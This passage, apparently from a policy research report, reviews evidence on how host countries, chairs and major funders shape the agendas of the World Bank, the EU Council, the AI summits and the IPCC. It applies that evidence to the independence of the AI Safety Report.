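Clark and Dolan looked for signs that borrowers had traded their UN votes for easier terms. Temporary members of the UN Security Council should do best in such a trade, because their votes are worth more. Clark and Dolan cite research by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland which found that these members receive 30 per cent fewer conditions at the IMF. At the Bank, they found that council membership made no detectable difference. The officials they interviewed could not recall anyone asking, or being asked, to weaken a loan's conditions.

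Clark and Dolan conclude that the Bank's staff themselves ease conditions for favoured borrowers. None of the officials believed that staff would deliberately remove conditions, but they found it plausible that staff would hurry a favoured borrower's loan, and a faster loan has to come with fewer required reforms. Some staff may do this to please the Bank's largest contributor. Others may share American views about which governments are responsible, because they are American, studied in the United States or deal with US officials all the time. Both motives lead to the same outcome, and Clark and Dolan think they may reinforce each other.

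This fits awkwardly with Stone's account of informal control at the IMF, in which the leading state intervenes rarely and only when it has a lot at stake. At the Bank, the tilt is small and spread over hundreds of loans. Both patterns could exist in one organization, with staff slightly favouring the leading state in ordinary times and the state itself intervening during a crisis. Clark and Dolan quote Stone to that effect.

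The result depends partly on how the researchers handled the data. Over 40 per cent of the observations lacked a value for at least one control variable, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. When they dropped the incomplete cases, UN voting still predicted the number of policy areas the conditions covered, but it no longer predicted the number of conditions. The same happened when they allowed for differences between individual years. A simpler model that used only variables with no missing values supported both results.

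The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Clark and Dolan developed the explanation after seeing the numbers, and the main finding surprised every official they interviewed. They take this surprise as a sign that the influence is indirect or unconscious, but officials would be just as surprised if staff were not responding to the United States at all. An election, for instance, could produce the same pattern by bringing in a government that votes with Washington more often and has already made the reforms the Bank would have demanded. Comparing a country with itself over time does not rule this out, because the votes and the reforms change together. Clark and Dolan also note that other researchers, including Malik and Stone, have looked for geopolitical influence at the Bank and not found it.

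### Headquarters or largest shareholder?

Clark and Dolan think it matters that the World Bank's headquarters are in Washington. US officials meet the staff regularly. US citizens made up a quarter of the staff between 2006 and 2015, while Indians, the next largest group, made up 6 per cent. But the United States also has the most votes at the Bank, the Bank's president has traditionally been an American, and the US Congress has special influence over the budget of the Bank's arm for the poorest countries.

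Their study can't separate these advantages, because all of them held throughout the period and for every borrower. It estimates a single quantity, namely how much the conditions increase as a borrower's votes move away from the American position. Call the part of it that comes from location *L* and the part that comes from money *M*, and ignore everything else. The data tell us that

*L* + *M* ≈ 5 per cent for each standard deviation.

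*L* could be 5 and *M* zero, or the other way round, or each could be 2.5. With data on another thousand loans from the same bank, we could estimate the total more precisely, but we still couldn't tell how much comes from each. The two effects also may not simply add together, because a nearby office might make it easier to use power that comes from money. In that case, neither would have the same effect alone.

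As a comparison with Europe, Clark and Dolan tested whether former colonies of the country holding the EU presidency received easier terms, and found no evidence that they did. The European estimate is much less precise than the American one, so it does not rule out some European influence. Even a clear result would not have separated the effect of location from that of shareholding, because European countries have neither the headquarters nor the largest shareholding.

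Separating the effect of location from that of money requires organizations whose host is not their main funder. The Asian Development Bank is in Manila, but Japan is one of its largest shareholders and has supplied all its presidents, and Clark and Dolan cite work on Japan's influence over it. Evidently a country can influence a bank's lending without hosting it. Clark and Dolan also recommend studying the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but it is in Beijing and China is its largest shareholder, so it has the same problem as the World Bank.

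Fleck and Kilby, in *World Bank Independence* (2001, revised 2005), studied World Bank lending to 110 countries from 1968 to 2002 and found signs of significant American influence that varied between presidential administrations. Kersting and Kilby, in *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?* (2016), re-examined four earlier studies and found that years of divided government in the United States drove the results. Kersting and Kilby suggest that presidents turn to the Bank when an opposing Congress limits their control over American foreign aid.

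The Bank stayed in Washington throughout, so its location can't explain the rise and fall in US influence. Being there could still make influence easier to exert when a US president wants it. This suggests that a host's domestic priorities would affect an AI assessment's agenda more than the location of its office would, and that the effect could come and go with elections.

The UN Environment Programme is a clearer example of location without money. Its headquarters have been in Nairobi since the 1970s, but Kenya is not among its main funders. Nairobi is far from New York and Geneva, where many of the agencies the programme works with have their offices. Any effect of the location probably comes less from Kenyan control than from who is willing to move there and which diplomats the staff see regularly. But because the headquarters have stayed in one city all that time, statisticians can't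 compare periods with different locations. The following sections cover bodies whose chair or host did change, and climate and biodiversity assessments with offices in several countries.

### Money with a purpose attached

A funder can have a say over an organization's work without hosting it. *Earmarked funding* is money that the donor assigns to a particular purpose, such as a country, a policy area or a single project. Members collectively decide how the organization spends its *core funding*. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) reports that earmarked money grew from almost none of development organizations' resources in 1990 to about half by 2020.

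Earmarking changes who sets priorities. Under core funding, a government that wants more work on a topic has to persuade other members. If the rules allow earmarking, that government can pay for the work itself. Members don't have to vote against other topics, because earmarked money has mostly come on top of core funding, which has stayed roughly stable.

Suppose an organization divides $10 million of core funding equally among ten topics, and one government then adds $5 million for cybersecurity. The other nine topics still get $1 million each, but each one's share of the total falls from 10 per cent to less than 7, while cybersecurity's rises from 10 per cent to 40. Staff time and meetings would probably shift towards cybersecurity too. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, describe a widespread concern that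 earmarked funds distort organizations' priorities in this way.

Heldt et al. (2022), citing Erin Graham's work, note in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* that governments tightened oversight of international bureaucracies while giving them more authority and money. Governments did so partly because they believed that some of these bureaucracies had overstepped their mandates. Heinzel and colleagues add that donors' interests diverged after the Cold War, and that parliaments and auditors at home wanted to know what each contribution had achieved. Earmarking a contribution lets a minister claim credit for a specific result.

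To test how this control affects project performance, Heinzel and colleagues compared earmarked projects with core-funded ones at the World Bank, the African, Asian and Caribbean development banks, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Their data cover 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020. The organizations' own evaluators had rated how well staff designed and supervised each project, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 1 to 6. They allowed for differences between countries, sectors and years. Earmarked projects performed worse than comparable core-funded ones and were less cost-effective.

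The biggest threat to this result is that donors may earmark money for projects they favor that would have gone badly however they were funded. The researchers tried to address this with a second statistical method, instrumental variables, which uses variation in earmarking unrelated to a project's quality. The result also depends on evaluations from inside the organizations. The researchers counted a project as earmarked if any of its money was, so their measure does not distinguish a small earmarked grant from full control by a donor.

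Heinzel and colleagues attribute the worse performance mainly to paperwork. Each donor wants its own reports and evaluations, which take staff time away from the project. A host can avoid adding to this work, because it already supervises the staff and needs no separate report. It may therefore have less reason than other donors to limit its control over the organization.

Hosting also resembles earmarking because a host contributes people and offices as well as cash, and a chair can't easily put these to other uses. If the host provides five cybersecurity specialists, the chair can't exchange them for labour economists, even with full authority over the report. A general grant would let the chair choose which specialists to hire. The voluntary contributions that help pay for the UN panel could also be tied to particular purposes.

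### When organizations keep their independence

Ranjit Lall finds that international organizations differ a great deal in how much independence they actually have, which complicates the impression these studies might give that independence is mostly a fiction. *Beyond Institutional Design* uses the first quantitative data set on how well international organizations perform, and finds that those with more freedom from governments perform better. Lall argues that governments are a bigger obstacle to performance than officials who pursue their own aims, the concern of many theorists, because governments use organizations to promote narrow national interests.

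*A Theory of Institutional Performance* (Lall, 2023) argues that what matters is how much freedom an organization has in practice, which depends on its expertise and on alliances with groups outside government. The paper is a chapter of a book that tests this argument on 54 institutions. Lall adds that formal design can't reliably establish or preserve such freedom. For example, the European Commission's treaties demanded complete independence, but its cabinets worked for national capitals.

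Lall studied something different from Heinzel and colleagues, but both found that control by governments is associated with worse performance. The causation could partly run the other way. Governments may interfere less with an organization that already does its job well, and a successful one will attract experts and allies more easily. The performance data also draw on evaluations by donors, who may rate an organization highly because they like what it does.

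Lall's argument suggests that the AI Safety Report's independence would depend less on the rule giving writers full discretion than on whether scientists and outside groups would publicly back the chair in a dispute with the host. The chair has more such support than a junior employee of the British institute, so the report's independence would be better protected in decisions the chair makes personally than in the routine work of collecting comments and preparing drafts.

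### From loans to chapters

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to choosing topics for a scientific report. World Bank staff design loans themselves, whereas AI Safety Report staff who wanted to favour the host would have to get their preference past the writers, the chair and the advisory panel. A 5 per cent bias in decisions that staff make alone might disappear when all these others are involved.

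On the other hand, borrowers know exactly what the Bank is demanding and will complain if the terms are harsh. When a topic is left out of an outline, nobody receives a refusal, and those who would have wanted it may not know that anyone considered it. Bias in choosing topics could therefore meet less resistance than bias in lending, particularly at the scoping stage.

The evidence from the European Commission is more comparable, because its officials choose what to put before governments. But commissioners are politicians, and the member states that nominated them openly expect something in return. Roberts's forecasters resemble the staff of an assessment more than anyone else in this literature, and their nationality made their work more accurate. If that carries over, a host's staff would improve coverage of the host's concerns, and the concerns of countries without staff in the secretariat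 would be covered less well because the staff knew less about them, though this would look much like neglect.

A real effect would be hard to detect in a series of reports. Clark and Dolan's estimate of 5 per cent, based on 595 loans, had a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of cases. If editions of a report varied as much as loans do, ten editions would give a standard error of about 15 points (2 × √(595 ÷ 10) ≈ 15). After a decade of annual reports, researchers could then detect only an influence of 30 per cent or more. They could get many more cases by looking within each edition, for instance by tracing which reviewers' comments changed the text, but they would need the secretariat's drafts and records.

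## What happens to an agenda when the chair or host country changes

The World Bank has never left Washington, so nobody can compare its lending under two hosts. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate EU laws, allows a new comparison every six months, when the presidency passes to another member state. The government holding the presidency convenes and chairs most of the meetings. The members, the voting rules and the permanent staff in Brussels stay the same.

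Member states settle the order of presidencies years ahead, so a government can't easily arrange to hold the chair when a law it cares about comes up. Rotation also helps separate the effect of the chair from the effects of a country's size and wealth. France's size and wealth hardly change during its presidency, so they can't explain why the Council would give more time to French priorities only while France presides.

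However, only the Council's chair rotates. The government holding the presidency doesn't employ the Council's staff or move its offices. The AI Safety Report has roughly the opposite arrangement, with a British office and an independent scientist as chair. The European evidence is therefore most useful for judging how much a government gains from controlling the timetable.

### Choosing what to discuss

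Tallberg (2003), in *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, argues that the chair can shape the agenda in three ways: putting new issues on it, giving existing issues more or less emphasis, and keeping issues off it. Most researchers had long thought the presidency carried responsibility without power, because the Commission writes the draft laws, a six-month term is short, and each chair inherits much of its agenda.

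*The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2019) summarizes two of Tallberg's cases from 1999. Finland used its presidency to establish a "northern dimension" in the EU's foreign relations by writing it into the work programme, adding it to the agendas of several groups of ministers and holding a conference on it. Germany went back on an informal agreement about a law on scrapped cars, delaying the final vote until the end of its term while it gathered enough countries to block the law. But Finland had lobbied for its idea for years before taking the chair, and few laws are as contested as the one on cars, so we can't learn much about an ordinary presidency from either case.

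*The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency* (Häge, 2017) uses meeting time to study what ordinary presidencies do. National officials work through the details of draft laws in working parties. There are never enough rooms and interpreters for these meetings, and one official from the presiding country decides who gets them. Häge collected the dates and lengths of the meetings from 1995 to 2014, covering 40 presidencies, and calculated the share of time that each of 17 policy areas received each month.

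After removing long-term trends, Häge divided the remaining ups and downs in each area into three parts: differences between presidencies, seasonal patterns, and everything else. The presidency's part is

presidency variance ÷ (presidency variance + seasonal variance + remaining variance).

If the three variances were 3, 1 and 6, for example, presidencies would account for 30 per cent of the total. They actually accounted for 37 per cent in research policy, 29 per cent in both telecommunications and development, and 28 per cent in fisheries. The figure exceeded 10 per cent in 14 of the 17 areas. In research, a typical presidency moved the area's share of meeting time by about 31 per cent of its average. With shifts of that size, an area that usually took 3 per cent of the time would get roughly 2 per cent under one chair and 4 per cent under another.

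Environmental policy showed no presidency effect. A single working party handles nearly all of it and by convention meets every week, which leaves the chair little to decide. If that explanation is right, a fixed routine can remove a chair's influence over a topic even when no written rule limits it.

Häge calls the study a "hoop test", one that could have refuted the idea of scheduling power but can't strongly confirm it. The study doesn't measure what each government wanted. A crisis that lasted from January to June would look like a presidency effect. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so any division of the calendar into six-month blocks would probably account for some of the variation. One could check this by starting the blocks three months late and seeing whether the effect shrinks.

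In *Through the Needle's Eye*, Warntjen measures what governments wanted, but only for environmental policy. The thesis covers 35 presidencies between 1984 and 2001. Warntjen estimates how much each presiding government cared about the environment from the space its parties gave the subject in their election manifestos, and compares this with the number of pending environmental proposals the Council dealt with during the term.

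Across all 35 presidencies, there was almost no relationship between a presidency's manifesto score and the share of pending proposals it dealt with (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). France in 1984 had the lowest score but dealt with 8 of 17 proposals, the highest rate in the period. Germany in 1994 had the highest score and dealt with 3 of 28. Leaving out these two presidencies raises the correlation to 0.30, and also leaving out Sweden in 2001 raises it to 0.37. With a full set of control variables and only 28 presidencies, Warntjen estimates that a one standard deviation increase in interest in the environment goes with 15.7 per cent more activity.

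Sweden was excluded for a good reason: its government gave nearly a third of its opening speech to the environment, so the manifesto score was clearly misleading. The other two exclusions are harder to defend, because those presidencies are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. With so few cases, the result depends on whether one accepts these exclusions.

Alexandrova and Timmermans (2013) found no effect in the European Council, the summit of heads of government, which also had a rotating chair until 2009. They looked at 25 presidencies held by Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain between 1976 and 2008. For each, they compared the topics in the government's main annual policy speech with those in the summit's published conclusions. The two agendas resembled each other, but no more closely when the country was in the chair. The resemblance varied a great deal between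 presidencies. The conclusions matched British priorities closely in 1998 and hardly at all in 2005, when the EU was dealing with the failed referendums on its constitution.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies looked at different things. Häge and Warntjen studied officials' meetings and the progress of individual laws, while Alexandrova and Timmermans studied a short text that every head of government reads before agreeing to it. Häge adds that the leaders' agenda has much less room. The difference fits what Biermann and Siebenhüner's environmental cases would lead us to expect, which is that organizers have more influence over technical matters than over those that ministers watch. Alexandrova and Timmermans could also have missed a modest effect, because a government's annual speech is a rough guide to what it wants from a presidency.

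*Entrepreneurs of Compromise* (Vaznonytė, 2022) finds that the rotating presidency also kept much of its power over the Council's agenda after the EU changed its rules in 2009, although it lost responsibilities in areas such as foreign policy. *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, Vaznonytė's study of presidency programmes from 1997 to 2017, finds that some policies stay on the agenda whoever presides, while the prominence of others changes considerably.

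### Changing what the Council decides

The Council's handbook for presidencies treats choosing topics differently from changing the result. It accepts that each presidency will set priorities, but requires the chair to be neutral in negotiations. Other governments have little reason to fight over these priorities because, as Häge's review points out, a hostile chair can delay a topic by at most six months. A permanent host could keep a topic out indefinitely, so members of an assessment have more reason to object to its priorities than EU governments have to object to a presidency's.

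Still, several statistical studies find that the chair also affects results. Thomson (2008), in *The council presidency in the European Union*, found that decisions were significantly more favourable to the country presiding when the Council adopted them. Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, found that the presidency adds to a country's bargaining power only in the final stages of a negotiation. Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, compared outcomes with what two bargaining models would predict without a presidency, and also found a benefit in the final stages.

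All three studies rely on versions of the same data set, in which experts estimated each government's position on a proposal and how close the result came to it. Because the studies look at adopted laws, they can all mistake a chair's choice of which laws to finish for power over what the laws say. Suppose a chair cannot change any law but can decide which ones to finish. Of ten proposals, five are heading for results the chair likes and five for results it dislikes. If it finishes four of the first group and one of the second, it will appear to have done well in 80 per cent of the adopted laws.

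Chairs do stall proposals they dislike. When Britain took over the presidency in 1992, it had serious reservations about a law limiting working hours, and it stalled the negotiations instead of trying to rewrite the text. Kleine argues that a chair with a stake in a proposal can't act as a credible broker, so it keeps the proposal off the agenda. If so, the studies of results partly measure the chair's control over timing.

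Case studies mostly find that chairs have little influence on the substance. In 2007, for example, Germany gave up its accommodating position on Russia to build a common one. But Tallberg's *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union* argues that the powers of the chair often tilt agreements towards the country that holds it. According to Häge's review, Tallberg found that France presented its own positions as compromises during the Treaty of Nice negotiations in 2000.

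The most surprising evidence concerns money. Aksoy found in 2010 that countries receive a larger share of the EU budget when they preside over the budget negotiations, and Carnegie and Marinov found in 2017 that countries holding the EU presidency direct more development aid to their former colonies. The other members can see who gains from a budget and could easily outvote the chair. Häge calls their tolerance a puzzle. Clark and Dolan found no similar benefit for former colonies at the World Bank, where the country holding the EU presidency doesn't chair anything.

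The evidence that a chair can change a topic's priority or delay it is stronger than the evidence that a chair can change results. In an AI assessment, a chair is therefore more likely to influence the scoping stage and the publication date than the wording of a finding.

### The AI summits

The summits that began at Bletchley Park have changed host every time.

| Summit | Title | Main themes | Final text | Support |
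|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks from the most capable models | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation, inclusion | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | About 60 countries and organizations, without the US or Britain |
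| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Skills, access, trust, energy efficiency, science, shared resources, growth | New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries and two organizations, including the US, Britain and China |
| Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | Prosperity for all; trustworthy, responsible and safe use | None yet | None yet |

The framing changed a great deal. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm from advanced models. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" discusses security, voluntary industry measures and policies that "enable innovation". Most of the rest concerns access to computing power, training and economic development. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*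 (2026) notes that this was the first summit in the series held in the Global South, and that many participants hoped it would help spread AI's benefits beyond a few American and Chinese companies.

India's influence is clear in the declaration, which opens with a Sanskrit motto and organizes its themes into seven *chakras*. On 10 February, nine days before the summit adopted the declaration, the Council of the European Union circulated the draft *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) to member states. The final version differs from that draft only in small corrections. This resembles the yes-or-no vote in Romer and Rosenthal's model more than a negotiation with free amendment. But the draft was already marked "revised", so other governments may have won changes earlier.

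The declaration committed its signatories to very little. The word "voluntary" appears in all seven thematic sections, and in most of them the signatories merely "take note" of an initiative. India may have kept control of the framing partly because it asked for no commitments. None of the earlier declarations was legally binding either, so this did not depend on the host.

The changes of host were also less abrupt than they appear in the list, and some of what looks like one host's agenda probably came from the previous host. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, and India co-chaired the one in Paris. The Paris statement was about "People and the Planet", and a year later India's three guiding themes were People, Planet and Progress (News On AIR, 2026). Switzerland worked closely with India to prepare its own bid, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026).

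### Other reasons the summits changed

Each host has held one summit, so every change of host is also a change of year. In the EU, researchers can compare several British presidencies decades apart. They won't be able to do the same for the AI summits soon, since Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the one from New Delhi. Stone's theory would attribute the disappearance of "safety" to the wishes of the strongest participant, whoever was hosting, but that can't be the whole explanation, because France had chosen the title "Action Summit" before the American election. Any host would also have faced more questions about access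 and jobs by 2026, because far more people were using AI than in 2023.

Switzerland is a rare case of a framing that changed while the host stayed the same. In November 2025, Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) listed human rights and fundamental rights as one focus of the summit. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities announced in August 2026 as prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority returns the word "safe" to the host's description. Neither priority mentions rights, though the detailed programme may still cover them.

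The Swiss cabinet itself decided the strategic direction of the 2027 Geneva summit and appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti to carry it out, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes a consultation that drew 55 submissions from outsiders, but the government was free to ignore them.

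A host has less freedom over a scientific report than over a summit. A summit host picks the title, sends the invitations and writes the first draft of the declaration, and it can drop the subject of risk without disputing any study. To do the same, the writers of a report would have to ignore published evidence and put their names to the result. Hosts' influence on the summits is therefore probably an upper limit on their influence on a report. The AI Safety Report is presented at these summits, but its 2026 edition narrowed to frontier risks instead of following their change of theme.

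### Shanghai

China has hosted the World AI Conference in Shanghai every year since 2018 and is now creating a permanent body there. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization at the conference in July 2025, days after the Trump administration published its AI plan. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

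Chinese officials describe their AI diplomacy mainly in terms of development. The Next Web (2026) reports that they promote an "AI Capacity Building for All" programme, offer poorer countries technology and training, and support a leading role for the UN. This is close to the framing in New Delhi, although India and China are rivals. Many developing countries want help getting access to AI, so two hosts competing for their support could arrive at similar agendas without either one imposing its own.

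China has also endorsed very different texts under other hosts. At Bletchley Park it signed the warning about catastrophic harm, and in New Delhi it signed the declaration that did not contain the word "risk". In September 2026, during the American presidency of the G20, its representatives joined a G20 statement supporting "pro-innovation" policy. A government's signature on a non-binding text is therefore weak evidence that it shares the host's priorities.

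China founded the new organization and also hosts it, so it will be hard to attribute the organization's framing to the location of its headquarters. The 29 members also chose to join a body based in Shanghai, so if its agenda differs from those of the summits, the membership could explain the difference as easily as the host.

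## Host countries in climate and biodiversity assessments

Climate assessments resemble the AI reports more closely than loans, EU laws or summit declarations do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the main climate body, has several hosts at once because different countries pay for the staff who help its scientists.

### A small centre and several national offices

The IPCC has 195 member countries and three working groups. Working Group I assesses the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts, and Working Group III ways to limit it. Governments agree on the scope of each assessment, elect its scientific leaders and nominate authors (InterAcademy Council, *Climate Change Assessments*, 2010). The elected leaders form a bureau, which includes the IPCC chair and two co-chairs for each working group, one from a developed country and one from a developing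 country.

The IPCC's small secretariat organizes the governments' meetings and manages the shared budget. It is housed in Geneva at the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency. The WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provide its two senior posts, according to the IPCC (2025). So Switzerland hosts the office but doesn't employ the people who run it.

Authors get most of their daily help from their working group's technical support unit (TSU), a small staff that also serves the group's co-chairs, usually at one country's expense. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, says in *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025) that the co-chair from the developed country is "supposed to bring support for a TSU with them". One government can therefore house, employ and pay the people who manage a working group's drafts,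 which is close to Britain's position in the AI Safety Report. But an IPCC government has this role only because other governments elected its candidate, and they elect a new bureau for the next assessment.

Support staff sometimes also write parts of an assessment. In *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*, a chapter of a 2024 book, Hannah Hughes recalls interviewing a member of Working Group I's support unit for the third assessment, who scheduled the work, ran meetings and supported the chair. She was also an author of the technical summary and made sure the science was "ok". One interview is not enough to establish how common such double roles were. Hughes's article *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC* examines support units alongside governments, the bureau, the secretariat and the authors to identify who has power over how the IPCC writes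 about climate change.

### From the outline to the approved summary

The seventh assessment, which authors are now writing, began with a scoping meeting in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024. The January edition of the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025) says that the IPCC received 2,210 nominations and that about 230 experts from 70 countries attended. Support staff organized the meeting, but the bureau chose whom to invite and the experts drafted the outlines. The co-chairs of Working Group III then wrote the papers for governments on that group's outline. Support staff who wanted to promote a topic would have had to do so indirectly, through how they prepared the meeting or advised the co-chairs.

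Governments could then undo the result. In Hangzhou, China, in February and March 2025, they reviewed the outlines of all three reports. Saudi Arabia and India objected to a chapter title that singled out "tipping points", thresholds beyond which a part of the climate system changes abruptly. The new title listed the phrase after "low-likelihood high-impact events" and "critical thresholds". About 20 countries wanted plain-language overviews of the chapters, but the idea failed because four opposed it. India also asked to add a chapter on monsoons and delete one on climate information and services, but got neither change. Skea told Keating and colleagues that the discussion was somewhat like approving a finished report.

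In author selection, support staff have more to do and governments have less control. Working Group III received 1,211 nominations for its main report. Its support unit took four days to compile them, produce statistics and map each nominee's expertise, using keywords the bureau had already agreed. Bureau members then ranked the nominees independently and spent three days in Geneva finalizing the teams, according to the October edition of the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025). A careless or slanted map of expertise could hide good candidates, but several people would have to miss the error. Governments nominate authors but don't vote on the final list. Russia complained in March 2026 that the selection had been unfair to it.

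Expert meetings give a host country a less obvious opportunity to influence an assessment. Working Group III's staff helped plan one on health and climate change, held in London in January 2026 with the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) says the working group will share the outcomes with all its authors. Saudi Arabia objected to the same practice for a workshop on tipping points, because governments had not endorsed the results. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC* (2026), Skea replied that expert meetings don't need governments' approval. Staff who help plan a meeting can therefore bring a topic to more than 200 authors without a vote, though the authors remain free to ignore it.

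Drafts go through three rounds of review: first by experts, then by experts and governments, and finally by governments alone. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes the support units as watchdogs that check how authors deal with comments but can only persuade them to act. In the second assessment, a Working Group III chapter valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Governments refused to approve the working group's report in July 1995. Agrawala, who worked for Working Group II during that assessment, thinks closer supervision of the authors could have prevented this, which suggests that the group's support unit had too little power over the text.

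Review also gives critics more weight than supporters. People who agree with a conclusion rarely write in, and a few objections can change a passage that most reviewers liked. During the second assessment, American industry groups submitted the same comments more than once, as individual experts, through organizations and within the US government's review. Support staff who decide which comments to press authors about could strengthen or weaken such campaigns, and their influence would not appear in any voting record.

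At the end of an assessment, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, but they don't approve the underlying chapters this way. A government can therefore strike a sentence from the summary but can't rewrite the chapter it came from. If a support unit biased the choice of authors or the handling of comments, approval would correct the bias only where it affected the summary and another government noticed.

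### How the first hosts got their groups

In *Origin and Design*, a chapter in the 2022 book *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Tora Skodvin asks why governments gave themselves such a large role in the panel. Some scholars had argued that science influences policy more when it is independent of policy.

In Agrawala's account, the United States shaped the IPCC's design more than any other country, although it was not the host and its own agencies disagreed about what they wanted. A 1985 workshop of scientists in Villach, Austria, had called for governments to start considering policy on climate change, and UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, wanted a treaty. The US Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the workshop's report. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty, while the White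 House wanted to avoid costly action. They compromised on an assessment run by governments, which postponed decisions but made a later treaty easier. The United States and the WMO reportedly also wanted to stop Tolba from controlling climate policy as he had controlled the ozone talks.

N. Sundararaman, a scientist on loan to the WMO from the US Federal Aviation Administration, influenced the IPCC's scope. He was working at the WMO when it drafted the resolution that led to the IPCC. He had started his career on an American assessment of the early 1970s that covered impacts as well as physical science, and he thought the new body should do the same. He helped write that breadth into the resolution and pressed the idea on his former colleagues in US agencies. He seems to have acted on his professional experience and tried to persuade his own government, which is the reverse of what critics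 of secondment fear. Malta and Tolba also pushed for a broader scope, wanting the IPCC to cover policy responses too.

By the IPCC's first meeting in November 1988, governments had decided that Britain would lead the working group on physical science, the Soviet Union the one on impacts and the United States the one on policy responses. Agrawala says the choice reflected both scientific capacity and power. Britain led the physical science group partly because it was already strong in that field, so the effect of hosting is hard to isolate.

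Other members constrained a host they distrusted. Western scientists had doubts about the Soviet Union's management of Working Group II, and the bureau pressed the group to let more outside experts review its chapters. The bureau imposed no review requirement on the American-led group, whose members were mostly lawyers and negotiators. The groups also covered different subjects, so one can't tell how much of this unequal treatment was political.

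### Britain and the Hadley Centre

John Houghton, the head of Britain's weather service, the Met Office, chaired Working Group I. He attended the IPCC's first meeting with David Fisk, the chief scientist at Britain's Department of the Environment. Fisk backed him for the chair, and the department promised to pay for the group's scientific and clerical support. Geoff Jenkins, a Met Office scientist who had just finished a secondment to the department, took charge of the support unit.

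Four days after the meeting, Houghton sent Fisk a national plan for climate research. It included more observation, but new money would go mainly to computer models that predict the climate. He wrote that research on past climates, using evidence such as tree rings, "probably needs little or no extra stimulation". The Ministry of Defence, which funded the Met Office, had no interest in predictions decades ahead, so Houghton needed the environment department as a customer.

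The result was the Hadley Centre for Climate Prediction and Research. It began with 15 existing Met Office staff, 11 new ones and a contract worth £5.7 million a year. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, opened it on 25 May 1990, the week scientists were finishing the IPCC's first report. The support unit had moved into the centre by then, and researchers who later studied it described a "hotline" between the two.

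British officials were firm that the centre should produce a *transient* run, in which carbon dioxide builds up gradually and the model calculates the warming along the way. Most earlier experiments with global climate models had doubled the carbon dioxide and waited for the climate to settle, which gives a final temperature but no dates. One adviser later explained that ministers rarely acted on an environmental problem unless they could see the damage, and a transient run would show the damage accumulating.

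Officials also set the deadline. One civil servant noted that the department needed "a definite product by 1992", before any climate convention. When the Met Office offered to deliver a transient run in 1993, someone at the department wrote "1992?" in the margin. The centre kept an old supercomputer running to finish in time, and the run went into the IPCC's supplementary report of 1992. Officials also pushed for regional forecasts, because people care most about what will happen where they live. Brian Hoskins, who led a network of university modellers, urged caution because a regional forecast is no more reliable than the global model it is based on.

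Other British scientists were less pleased. A senior member of the university network recalled that the government had not consulted academics, and compared the new centre to a spider in a web made of everyone else's work. Tom Wigley, of the Climatic Research Unit in Norwich, wrote to the department that his unit was already Britain's climate change centre. Officials thought the unit too small for the modelling they wanted, and they liked that the Met Office was used to taking instructions. One adviser said university researchers tended to pursue interesting questions rather than the important ones the department wanted answered.

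### Did hosting favour global climate models?

The case that it did rests on timing and on Houghton's own account. He proposed the expansion within days of taking the chair, and in an oral history he called the IPCC "key" to the centre's creation. He led both the working group and the weather service that stood to gain from a larger modelling programme. The support unit then worked in the same building as the modellers, and the IPCC's needs continued to shape the centre's priorities in later assessments.

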